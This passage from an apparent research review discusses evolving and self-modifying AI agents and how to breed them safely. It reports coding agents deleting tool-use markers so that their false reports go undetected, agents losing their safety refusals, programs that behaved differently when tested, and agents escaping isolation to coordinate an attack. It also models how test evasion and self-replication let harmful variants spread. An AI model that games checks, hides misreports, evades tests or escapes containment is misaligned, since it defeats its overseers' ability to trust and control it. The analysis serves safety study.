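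Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune ran into a subtler problem in 2015. They wanted to evolve networks that could learn which foods were poisonous, so they changed the poisonous foods every generation to prevent networks from inheriting the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and used few of their inputs. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. The score counted good and bad meals correctly, but the test environment contained a pattern that real meals would not. Like the animals that loved red berries, these networks would fail as soon as the pattern changed.

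Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose 32 such stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that these failures occur in many kinds of system, but not how often. None of these failures requires an agent with goals. A stack of blocks that falls over, for example, has no intent to deceive. A better measure generally solved the problem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, produced a more worrying example. Zhang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to reduce these false reports. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. Although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone, one agent removed the code that recorded them. The detector could then no longer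 find false reports, so the agent got a perfect score.

As with GenProg, the measure depended on something the agent could change. Here, however, a language model wrote the change after reading instructions that forbade it, which makes it harder to dismiss as an accident of random mutation. The change still does not show that the agent wanted to deceive its developers, because a program that only pursued a better score would also remove the markers as a quick way to make reported errors disappear.

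### Losing earlier safety training

Unlike Sims's creatures, agents built on language models usually start out with some training to refuse harmful requests, so they can also fail by ceasing to refuse them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four ways such agents change themselves: retraining the underlying model, storing memories, making tools, and rearranging the steps of their work (the "workflow").

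| What changed | What the test counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (coding exercises it set itself) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Model (computer-use agent) | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Unsafe cases when making and reusing tools | No comparison | 65.5% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

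In the first row, a 14-billion-parameter model invented programming problems and trained on its own solutions. Three similar models also became less safe, by 4.5 to 7 percentage points. But this model and one of the others started from "base" versions of Qwen2.5, which their makers had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, so their decline can hardly be a loss of safety training. The fall was steeper when Shao and colleagues tested whether the two coding models would write malicious software, with refusals dropping from about a third to 0.6 and 5 per cent.

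The computer-use agent provides clearer evidence. Before it trained on tasks of its own choosing, it refused some harmful instructions, such as a request to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. After the training, it started work on the video. It also became much more likely to fall for phishing websites, with unsafe completions rising from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. However, unsafe completions involving captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent. General carelessness would not explain the lost refusals, because the agent had previously recognised those requests as harmful.

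The memory result is larger but has a different cause. The agent, based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then added those notes to its instructions and asked it to write malicious code. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's weights never changed, so the notes weakened the effect of its training without erasing it, and deleting them would restore the original agent.

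Agents also learned bad shortcuts from other memories. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe actions rose sharply. Shao and colleagues also wrote histories of past successes for 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to leading models. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before at the expense of the customer or the company. Without the histories, they never did so. This comparison isolates the effect of the histories, but it doesn't show how often agents would collect such memories on their own.

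The figure for tools is the weakest evidence of change because there is no comparison from before the agents began making tools. Across eight models, agents made or reused tools unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases, with an average of 65.5. The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model. These figures may mostly reflect how often language models write insecure code. In a related test, agents had to package software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, and even the best model refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. That model refused 69 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to check whether the software was safe, so it could often recognise the danger but had not been checking for it.

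Simple probability can explain much of the workflow result. The search for the steps that scored best on programming problems produced a workflow that makes three attempts and picks the best. Suppose each attempt refuses a harmful request 36.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the final step always chooses working code over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do, which has a probability of $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent. The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. Three attempts by the same model at the same request won't be fully independent, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that the final step tended to pick more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful. But the calculation shows how a system can become much less safe without any change in the model's willingness to help with an attack.

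Most of these agents changed one at a time, without competing to reproduce, so the experiments are better evidence about self-modification than about Darwinian selection.

### Acquiring a new goal

Systems from falling blocks to coding agents have repeatedly exploited faulty measures. The computer-use agent provides reasonable evidence that self-training can reduce an agent's refusals, though the other results in the same study have several causes. Evidence that evolution gives agents new goals is much weaker and depends on what counts as a goal.

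Researchers have shown that evolved agents can acquire goals, if "goal" is defined modestly. The creatures in Ackley and Littman's world inherit ratings that evolution can change, and they learn behaviour that raises those ratings. Bailey's agents change what they find rewarding. In both cases, however, the designers built a component for goals into each agent and let evolution determine its contents. The simulations show that such goals can evolve and guide behaviour, but not that a general-purpose agent would develop them without a component designed for them.

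The theoretical argument about hidden goals needs evidence of an agent that keeps pursuing an outcome in unfamiliar conditions, finds new ways to reach it when the old ones stop working, and does so even when its score no longer depends on it. None of the cases above meets that standard. The networks that relied on food and poison alternating would fail if the order changed. The coding agent removed the markers when doing so improved its score, and one such success doesn't show whether it had a lasting goal of avoiding detection or was just trying to finish the task.

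The refund agent comes closer, because it applied a rule from one case to later customers. But it may have given refunds to get high ratings, because its notes recommended them, or because it had come to value refunds for their own sake. Telling such agents to treat their memories as references and judge each case for themselves reduced the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. This suggests some of the behaviour was only a habit that an instruction could override, but does not explain the rest.

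An experimenter could narrow down why the refund agent gives needless refunds by changing one thing at a time. If it stops once it can no longer see ratings, it was probably pursuing the ratings. If it stops only when someone deletes its notes, it was following the notes. If it continues without either and starts splitting large refunds into small ones to stay below a new approval limit, its developers would have good reason to say it had acquired a goal of its own.

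## Evidence on whether selection can be steered towards safe agents

A breeder who has produced one safe population needs to know whether the same conditions would produce another. If chance events early in a run decide how it ends, one safe population is weak evidence that the next run will produce another. This dependence on earlier chance events is called contingency. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made it famous by asking whether anything like humans would appear again if the "tape of life" were replayed. Researchers can run this kind of experiment in a digital world by restarting it with different random numbers.

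### Do repeated runs end in the same place?

In *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam describe 19 runs of Cosmos, a world of self-copying programs much like Tierra. Every run began with the same 64 programs and the same settings, and only the random seed differed. Taylor and Hallam took ten readings of each measure during each run and compared every pair of runs.

Population size, lifespan and copying errors were much the same in all the runs, but seven other measures, including program length, copying time and diversity, varied. On average, each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. But when Taylor and Hallam compared the changes between successive readings instead of the readings themselves, nearly all the differences disappeared. The runs were evolving in a similar way, and small chance differences added up until the outcomes diverged.

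The test may exaggerate how much the runs diverged. If one run gets ahead by luck and stays ahead, all ten readings show it ahead, and the test counts one chance event as ten pieces of evidence. Cosmos programs also interacted little with one another, so the result may not hold in environments with many parasites or competitors.

Taylor and Hallam estimated that a rerun has at most a two-in-three chance of matching the original run. They therefore recommended running every experiment nine times, since eight reruns have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one different outcome. Nine runs are sensible for seeing the usual variety of outcomes, but safety often depends on rare ones. If one run in 100 produces harmful agents, there is a 91 per cent chance that nine runs will produce none. Seeing harmful agents at least once with 95 per cent probability would take 299 runs.

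In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami moved copies of evolved populations of computer programs into new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness. History mattered more when the new environment resembled the old one than when it was very different. In both cases, the programs soon lost the ability to perform computations that were no longer rewarded.

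That last result suggests that a safe habit bred into agents could disappear once selection for it stops. Computations take up processor time, though, so selection favoured agents that lost them. A habit without such a disadvantage might last longer.

### Forking a run to find where it turned

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed studying contingency specifically for safety. A researcher would run an open-ended search for a while, fork it into several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. Forking the same run at several points would show when its outcome became likely. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018) reviews several kinds of replay experiment in biology. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the biological evidence too mixed for a simple conclusion.

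Researchers have since forked runs in Avida, though not to study safety. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) gave programs a path to follow. Numbers signalled left and right turns, but the numbers differed for each program, so it had to learn them during its life. After about 3,600 generations, the most common program could do this reliably in only 16 of 200 populations.

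Ferguson and Ofria then traced the ancestry of the successful programs in four of these populations. They restarted evolution 50 times from each of many ancestors and counted how often learning evolved again. In every lineage, a single step of one or two mutations raised the chance that learning would evolve by 36 to 64 percentage points.

These four steps would have attracted little attention at the time. One made the program fitter, one made it less fit, and two had no effect on fitness. Learning appeared between 8 and 91 steps later. In one lineage, the chance of learning evolving rose above 50 per cent, then fell back to 20 per cent because later mutations dismantled useful code that the program wasn't yet using. Four steps later, it jumped to 92 per cent.

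If harmful abilities arise in the same way, watching only what agents do will not reveal when the danger increases. Forking could reveal it, but it requires dozens of extra runs for every point examined.

The estimates also depend on what the researcher copies. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson compared several ways of starting a replay, using more than 176 million replays of a very simple evolutionary model. Filling a new population with clones of a successful program's ancestor, as in the Avida study, overestimated the chance of success, because in the original run a promising mutant might have died out before it spread. Cloning the most common program of the time underestimated it. A safety researcher would do better to copy the whole population, which is easy in most digital worlds.

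Escondo and Ferguson list earlier digital replay experiments on subjects such as recovery from extinction and the role of harmful mutations, but none on safety. The method Ecoffet and colleagues wanted therefore exists and works, but nobody seems to have used it for their purpose.

### Searching without ever testing a harmful variant

Evolution normally tests a variant by running it, which is dangerous if the variant turns out to be catastrophic. Ecoffet and colleagues call the alternative selective discovery. In one version, the search keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, and the designer lists which kinds are wanted and which are forbidden. The designer controls only which kinds reproduce. The aim is to find excellent candidates of every wanted kind without ever producing a good one of a forbidden kind. In a simpler version, the aim is to find as many new robot behaviours as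 possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall.

Nobody appears to have published results on either challenge. The closest experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Trial without Error* (2018), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person block catastrophic moves while a program learned to play Atari games. A second program learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe when the forbidden moves were simple. When they were more complex, it only made catastrophes rarer, because the learning program found situations that the blocker misclassified.

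Evolution adds the problem of knowing which harmless variants lead to harmful ones. In the lineage where the chance of learning jumped to 92 per cent, Ferguson and Ofria examined every program within two mutations of the one responsible for the jump. Only 9 of about 56 million pairs of mutations produced learning, compared with 2 before the jump. In another lineage, none did. A filter that checked variants up to two mutations ahead would have flagged almost nothing in either lineage.

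A designer might still avoid some harmful variants by leaving out abilities they need, such as network access. This is easier than predicting evolution, but it also rules out useful agents that need the same abilities.

### Foxes bred for tameness

Breeders have changed the temperament of animals without being able to predict individual mutations. In the most famous experiment, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the experiment in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The founders were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. Experimenters tested how each cub reacted when they offered it food and tried to touch it. They typically let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed.

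The tamest class of foxes wagged their tails, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of cubs belonged to this class, rising to 35 per cent by the twentieth and between 70 and 80 per cent after 40 years. The experimenters limited the foxes' contact with people to select for inherited tameness rather than the effects of training.

Critics later questioned what the experiment shows about domestication. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2020) traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. The foxes were therefore not wild when the experiment began, and some features that had supposedly appeared as side effects of tameness, such as spotted coats, already existed on the Canadian farms.

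This criticism weakens the popular story that selection for tameness turned wild foxes into something like dogs within a few decades. It has much less effect on the claim that selection changed their behaviour, because the Siberian team also kept foxes that it did not select for tameness and bred another line for aggression, and the lines behaved very differently.

The fox experiment is encouraging for breeding safe agents, but it was an easier case. The experimenters could observe the trait they wanted, and the foxes did not know what the test was for. The experimenters could also select almost entirely for one trait, whereas a developer wants agents that are both capable and safe. If the two traits are unrelated and the developer keeps one agent in ten, it can require only that an agent be in the top 32 per cent for each. If more capable agents tend to be less safe, the developer will have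 to accept less capability or less safety.

Control over breeding mattered too. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast the foxes with attempts to intervene in whole ecologies. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees". People released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, but the toads had no effect on it and did serious ecological damage.

### Selecting cages of hens and populations of beetles

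The fox breeders judged animals one at a time. This method can favour animals that do well by harming their neighbours, as often happens in a crowded cage. In a cage of nine hens, for example, one bully might lay 20 extra eggs a year but cause each of the other eight to lay 10 fewer. A breeder who picks the best layer in the cage will pick the bully, while one who compares whole cages will reject this cage because it produces 60 fewer eggs than a cage without a bully.

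William Muir tried the second approach at Purdue University and reported the results in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He housed related hens together and selected or rejected each family as a group. He left their beaks untrimmed, so they could injure one another badly. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third. By the fourth, it was similar to that of unselected hens living alone. Annual egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mainly because more hens survived.

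Relatedness probably helped, as it did with the robots that signalled where food was, because selecting a cage of related hens meant selecting hens that were fairly alike.

The biologist Michael Wade had already shown that selection on groups can also produce harmful behaviour. In *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976), he worked with flour beetles, which eat the eggs and young of their own species. Every 37 days, he founded new populations from the largest existing ones in one treatment and from the smallest in another. The two treatments diverged within three or four generations, partly because cannibalism changed. Selection for small populations favoured beetles that ate more of the young.

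Populations in which Wade did not select on group size also shrank, from more than 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Competition among individual beetles alone made the groups less productive. Selecting the largest populations countered this decline, while selecting the smallest added to it.

Developers face the same choice when agents work in teams. If a developer copies the top scorer from each team, an agent can gain by taking credit for its teammates' work or getting in their way. Copying entire teams removes much of that advantage, but it leaves the developer with fewer units to choose between, and a lazy or harmful agent could survive in an otherwise excellent team. A team could also score well by harming people outside it, unless the score counted that harm.

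### Programs that stopped replicating when tested

Unlike the foxes and hens, programs in Avida adapted to the way they were measured. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs cope with high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, he tried to prevent them from replicating any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

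At first, replication rates stayed constant, as Ofria intended. Then they began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment always gave programs the same inputs, while the main world gave them varied ones. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating when they received them, so they appeared dead during the test but replicated quickly in the main world.

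Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main world. This helped, but the programs kept getting faster. They now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. A program that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, half of its kind would replicate faster in the main world.

The method that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent in the main world and delete any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. A breeder can use this method when they can measure the unwanted trait directly and in time. It would be little help against an agent whose first harmful act was irreversible.

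Selection kept the mutants that the test failed to remove, and some of them happened to respond to the test's inputs. None of these programs understood that it was being tested. An agent that can tell when it is being tested could survive the test in the same way without needing a chance mutation.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a way to study related failures with few resources before agents leave a simulation. Researchers could evolve agents in a crude simulation, then test them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. With POET, for example, they could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the obstacle courses in a better physics engine. This should reveal agents that depend on quirks of the first simulation, but not agents that behave well in both simulations and badly elsewhere.

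### How good a test has to be

A simple model shows how good a test must be to keep a harmful variant from spreading. Let $p_t$ be the variant's share of the population in generation $t$, and $s$ its fitness advantage over harmless agents. Before agents reproduce, testers catch and remove each harmful one with probability $c$. The odds of picking a harmful agent rather than a harmless one then change by the same factor every generation:

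$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=(1+s)(1-c)\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The variant shrinks only if $(1+s)(1-c)$ is less than 1, which means that $c$ must be greater than $s/(1+s)$. With a 10 per cent advantage, testers have to catch more than 9.1 per cent of harmful agents in every generation. If the variant starts as one agent in 1,000, the results are as follows:

| Chance of catching a harmful agent | Change in odds per generation | Result |
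|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10% | Half the population after 73 generations |
| 5% | +4.5% | Half the population after 157 generations |
| 9% | +0.1% | Half the population after about 6,900 generations |
| 10% | −1% | Odds halve about every 69 generations |
| 20% | −12% | Odds halve about every 5 generations |

These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured $s$ and $c$ for a harmful trait in a population of AI agents, but they illustrate how a moderately good test can outweigh a small advantage if the breeder repeats it every generation. The result also depends on how long the breeding lasts. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, harmful agents would make up only about 3 per cent of the population after 80 generations.

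The model assumes that the advantage and the chance of detection stay constant, that each test is independent of earlier ones, and that testers never remove harmless agents by mistake. If testers mistakenly remove 5 per cent of harmless agents, they have to catch more than 13.6 per cent of harmful ones, instead of 9.1 per cent.

The model also leaves out luck and new mutations. A single harmful agent may leave no descendants even if selection favours it. If the number of offspring varies at random in the usual way, a lone mutant whose odds would grow by 4.5 per cent a generation has about a one-in-twelve chance of establishing itself. But new mutants may keep appearing. If testers catch 20 per cent of harmful agents, and one harmless agent in 10,000 produces a harmful successor each generation, the harmful share settles at about one in 1,200 rather than falling to zero.

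The assumption of a constant chance of detection is the most likely to fail. If a harmful variant can recognise the test, as Ofria's programs did, $c$ is zero for that variant, so it grows by 10 per cent a generation no matter how often the breeder repeats the test. Even if it starts as one agent in a million, it makes up half the population after 145 generations.

### Test environments that evolve too

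A breeder can make evasion harder by changing the tests. POET changes its obstacle courses to teach its walkers, and the same approach can also find faults. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves the surroundings of AI agents while they do ordinary jobs. Each job has a hidden safety rule, and both the job and the rule stay fixed. The system changes only things the agent can see, such as files, tools and stored memories, and uses the results to choose further changes.

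Chen and colleagues tested 15 agent programs with five language models each. Across the 75 combinations, 85.0 per cent of attempts to make an agent break its rule succeeded. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 broke their rule least often, in 59.2 per cent of attempts, and those using DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 94.7 per cent. The same agents completed 87 per cent of the jobs in their original form, so most were competent at the work.

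Evolving the environment exposed faults that simpler tests missed. Its advantage over changing only the agent's instructions was about 2 percentage points in the simplest tasks and more than 17 in the most complex. In the runs that Chen and colleagues analysed for delayed failures, the agent's first unsafe output came a median of 37 actions after it first used altered information. Many of these agents would have passed a test that stopped after 20 or 30 actions.

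The high failure rates don't measure how often agents break rules in normal use, because the system was searching for conditions that would make them fail. The scoring is also not fully independent, because an attempt counted as successful only if both a fixed program and the language model GLM-5.2 classified it as a success, and GLM-5.2 was one of the five models under test.

More importantly for breeding, Chen and colleagues did not change the agents in response to their failures. The experiment shows that environments that evolve can expose faults, but not that selecting the agents with the fewest faults would produce safer descendants. A population bred in such an arena might learn to recognise its attacks. Breeders would need to test the agents in environments not used for selection to tell whether they had become safer or had only adapted to the arena.

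Agents differ in how often they fail, which gives selection variation to act on. The choice of language model accounted for 73.6 per cent of the variation in failure rates, and the software around it for 25.2 per cent. These figures come from existing products, and deliberate breeding might find software that differs more. But if the proportions are typical, developers who evolve only the code around a frozen model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, leave the larger source of unsafe behaviour unchanged.

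## Containing the environments and controlling reproduction

Tests miss some harmful agents, so a breeder also has to limit what those agents can reach and whether they can multiply. This was easy in early artificial-life worlds, because their programs could not run anywhere else.

### Programs that were only data

Ray's first ideas for evolving machine code carried a risk that the programs would spread to other computers, as a student's worm had done across the internet in November 1988. The artificial-life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested using a simulated computer instead. Ray's system, Tierra, therefore uses a machine language that no physical computer has been built to run. A simulator carries out each instruction inside the simulator's own block of memory. Ray's *Containment* (1995) argues that on a real machine the programs are just data, no more likely to work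 than a Mac program on an IBM PC.

Tierra's small instruction set mattered as much to containment as its unusual language. The original Tierra had no instruction for opening a file or contacting another computer, so programs could not evolve to do either unless the simulator had a fault. Evolved agents have repeatedly exploited faults in simulated physics, and Tierra's programs could similarly have evolved to exploit a bug that let them write outside their own blocks of memory.

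### Ray's plan for a network

In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) wanted evolving programs to travel between computers. On a single machine, he explained, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly beats anything more complex. He hoped a network would change this. Volunteers would donate spare processing time on thousands of computers, with more available at night. Programs that could sense where computers were idle would do better, and some might migrate around the planet to stay on its dark side. They couldn't all crowd onto the same idle machine, so they would also have to adapt to one another.

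Ray's safety argument relied on the software between the programs and the real network. The *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that this software does not mutate, copy itself or migrate, so every volunteer has to install it by hand. It gives the evolving programs some memory but no access to the disk. When a program tries to move to a network address, the software substitutes the closest matching address of a computer that also runs Tierra. He planned hard limits on how much each program could send, and Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

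Ray compared the system to email, writing that people are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, yet their messages cause no problems on the network because they are just data. The comparison was poor because email can cause harm. In 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world as an email attachment that sent itself to the contacts of people who opened it. Data becomes dangerous when software runs it or a person acts on it. Neither was likely with Tierra's messages, so Ray's conclusion was sounder than the comparison he used to support it.

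Shimomura and others who discussed the plan did not consider escape a realistic danger. They worried more that someone might flood the network with programs that secretly did work such as code-breaking, or use its activity data to infer when volunteers were at their desks.

Ray also planned what to do with useful programs. People would move them from an ecosystem setting to a breeder setting by capturing them and breeding them for a task. They would probably "neuter" the programs before sale so that they couldn't multiply or mutate on a customer's computer. But he also suggested translating the finished programs into code that real machines could run directly, for speed. That would have removed the simulated computer, the strongest barrier in the design, and much of the containment it provided would have depended on the programs' sterility instead.

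### Agents with ordinary tools

Agents built on language models lack Tierra's barrier. They read ordinary text, write ordinary code and use the same programs as people. A file of instructions that works for one agent will probably also work for an agent running a similar model on another computer. An agent that can run commands can do almost anything its account permits, so its developer has to block particular uses of general abilities, whereas Ray could leave such abilities out of Tierra.

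Such barriers failed in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

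Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. Without being asked to cooperate, they formed large teams to cheat on their tests, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had expected to find a few separate breakouts, or several agents that one agent had started. The account is independent of OpenAI but early, because the investigators spent a total of six days there.

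The incident is strong evidence that isolation can fail and that agents can coordinate on a large scale without being instructed to. It is not evidence that selection makes agents try to escape, because these agents did not evolve by competing to reproduce.

Both findings matter for evolving populations. If agents in a breeding experiment could exchange messages, a trick one agent discovered could spread to the rest without any agent reproducing. Testers who treated each agent as an independent case would underestimate the risk, because 1,000 agents could all fail in the same way at once.

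### How breeding could turn into an ecosystem

People can lose control of reproduction gradually, without a dramatic escape. Suppose a company publishes an assistant that keeps its character and working notes in persistent text files, so what it learns continues to affect it. The assistant can also change itself. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw users can already install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent rewrite its configuration, prompts and memory without asking.

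Users then share the files of assistants they like, and other users modify them again. The process now has variation, heredity and selection, though people still do the copying. Boudry would call this breeding. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how close AI is to the next step, in which assistants set up copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting.

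A simple threshold separates a population that needs people from one that doesn't. Let $m$ be the average number of new copies that each copy makes by itself before someone deletes it. If people stop copying the assistant and $m$ is below 1, the population dies out, after each remaining copy has left an average of

$$m+m^2+m^3+\cdots=\frac{m}{1-m}$$

further copies. With $m=0.2$, that is a quarter of a copy. With $m=0.9$, it is nine. If $m$ is above 1, the population can keep growing without any help.

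A population below the threshold can still be dangerous, because each new copy is another chance for a change that raises $m$. Suppose 1,000 assistants escape, and one new copy in 1,000 has a change that lifts $m$ to 1.1. If the number of copies each assistant makes follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that they found a population that keeps growing is about 4 per cent when $m$ starts at 0.2 and nearly 80 per cent when it starts at 0.9. Nobody has measured $m$ for real agents outside a laboratory, though a measurement would be more useful than a general statement that an agent can or can't replicate.

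### Drift on Moltbook

Many people have released persistent agents into a shared space on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where the agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) tracked 148,000 of them for about a month and scored how closely each agent's posts matched its persona, the description of its character and interests on its profile. A higher score means a closer match. For 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents that could be compared, the match was weaker after the agent's most popular post than before it. The average score fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

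Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities, but there are other explanations. Agents in general drifted from their personas during their first week, with scores for their posts and comments falling from 0.509 to 0.476, and the study has no comparison group of similar agents without a popular post. Also, 57 per cent of all posts on the site, and 96 per cent of those on 9 February, were strings of code for trading a token. Feng and colleagues don't describe removing these posts from the comparison. If ordinary posts score 0.345 and token posts score 0.1, an agent that switches to token posts a little over a third of the time will show the full average decline, whatever votes it receives.

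The measure is also doubtful. When Feng and colleagues paired personas with random posts and comments, the median score was 0.49. The agents in the comparison scored well below this even before their most popular posts, so many of them may never have followed their personas much.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion with the same text-comparison model. It found that agents largely ignored feedback and barely adapted to those they interacted with. Each agent's direction seemed to come from its underlying model or its initial prompt. The site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual posts stayed diverse and no agent kept its influence for long. The two studies are compatible if agents drift from their personas for reasons that have little to do with votes.

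People also controlled Moltbook more than its reputation suggests. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that human-written files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that people got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), every agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carries it out, so the site's operators could change the whole population's behaviour by editing that one file. After they restricted what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, activity fell by 88 per cent, whereas a limit on comments had no visible effect.

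*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions documented cases in which agents that can edit their own files changed personality or became hostile. Self-editing is a more direct route to lasting change than votes are.

Sheth and colleagues cite Moltbook as an early sign of the dynamics they fear. The sign is weak because votes on Moltbook determine which posts are popular, not which agents multiply. Selection among agents would begin if owners started copying the files of popular agents.

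### Central control of reproduction

Müller and colleagues want to prevent uncontrolled copying altogether. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary ranks central control of reproduction above every other measure.

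Controlling reproduction would keep dangerous agents from multiplying without permission, even if they had passed every test. It would also be the most burdensome of the proposals. Companies start extra copies of an agent whenever they have more work for it, and each copy would need approval. Covering published models as well would require an authority to know what people run on their own computers. Nobody has tried this on a large scale. Researchers do control reproduction in experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but there one team runs the whole system.

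Imperfect control can still help. If each agent would otherwise make three copies, blocking more than two-thirds of them would shrink the population. But imperfect control, like an imperfect test, favours variants that evade it. A variant that gets half its copies through would average 1.5 successful copies and spread. Partial control could therefore give people time, which may be enough if they use it to find and delete the evasive variants.

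Central control also creates a new weakness. Anyone who took over Moltbook's checklist could have sent the same harmful instruction to every agent that followed it. A central system for approving copies would be an equally attractive target.

### Five properties and a family tree

Rana and Singh would first find out whether a system can evolve at all. Their assessment asks about five properties, which apply to three of the systems in this field as follows:

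| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Moltbook agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies | Yes | Only when the surrounding system chooses a parent | No, people set agents up |
| Passes on changes | Yes | Yes, in its code | If someone copies its files |
| Varies | By random copying errors | By rewriting its code | By human edits, and sometimes its own |
| Faces selection | Through scarce memory and processor time | Through benchmark scores | Through its owner's choices |
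| Can act on the outside world | No | Restricted during tests | Yes, through the internet |

Judging a system's risk by counting its properties would be misleading. Tierra fully has four of the five properties and is harmless because it lacks the fifth. A Moltbook agent is much further from Darwinian evolution, yet it can already send spam. The assessment is most useful for noticing when a system gains the property it was missing, such as when a developer gives an evolving population access to the internet.

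The list could also raise false alarms. To show why the assessment is urgent, Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent improves its prompts, skills and memory during one long run. That agent varies and keeps its changes, as any learning agent does. It would become a lineage only if it produced other agents that inherited those changes.

For high-impact systems, Rana and Singh would require lineage records, a kind of family tree covering prompts, memories, tools, model merges and settings. If one agent proved dangerous, its developer could trace its ancestors and find every other agent that had inherited the same fault. Ofria has already used records of descent in Avida to delete programs that had evolved to replicate faster. But if 300,000 users each had an agent that changed its memory 100 times a day, the developer would have to keep 30 million new records daily,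 many containing private information. The records would also miss copies made outside the system, and an agent might tamper with them, much as one coding agent removed the markers its developers used to detect false reports.

Their release thresholds, mostly prohibitions and requirements, would bar agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would run in an isolated environment with independent logs of risky actions. Developers would also have to test before release whether agents accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Signatures would stop an unauthorised variant only on computers that check for them, and the OpenAI incident suggests that isolation alone is not enough.

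Many of these measures are ordinary security practice, so developers could adopt them quickly. But Rana and Singh present no trial of the whole scheme. They call for measurable thresholds but propose no numbers, such as a maximum for $m$.

### Oversight that changes with the system

Lineage records help people trace a fault after someone has found it. Sheth and colleagues focus on finding new kinds of fault while the system runs. They suggest overseers that evolve alongside the agents, and layered monitoring, in which a program that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better program or to a person.

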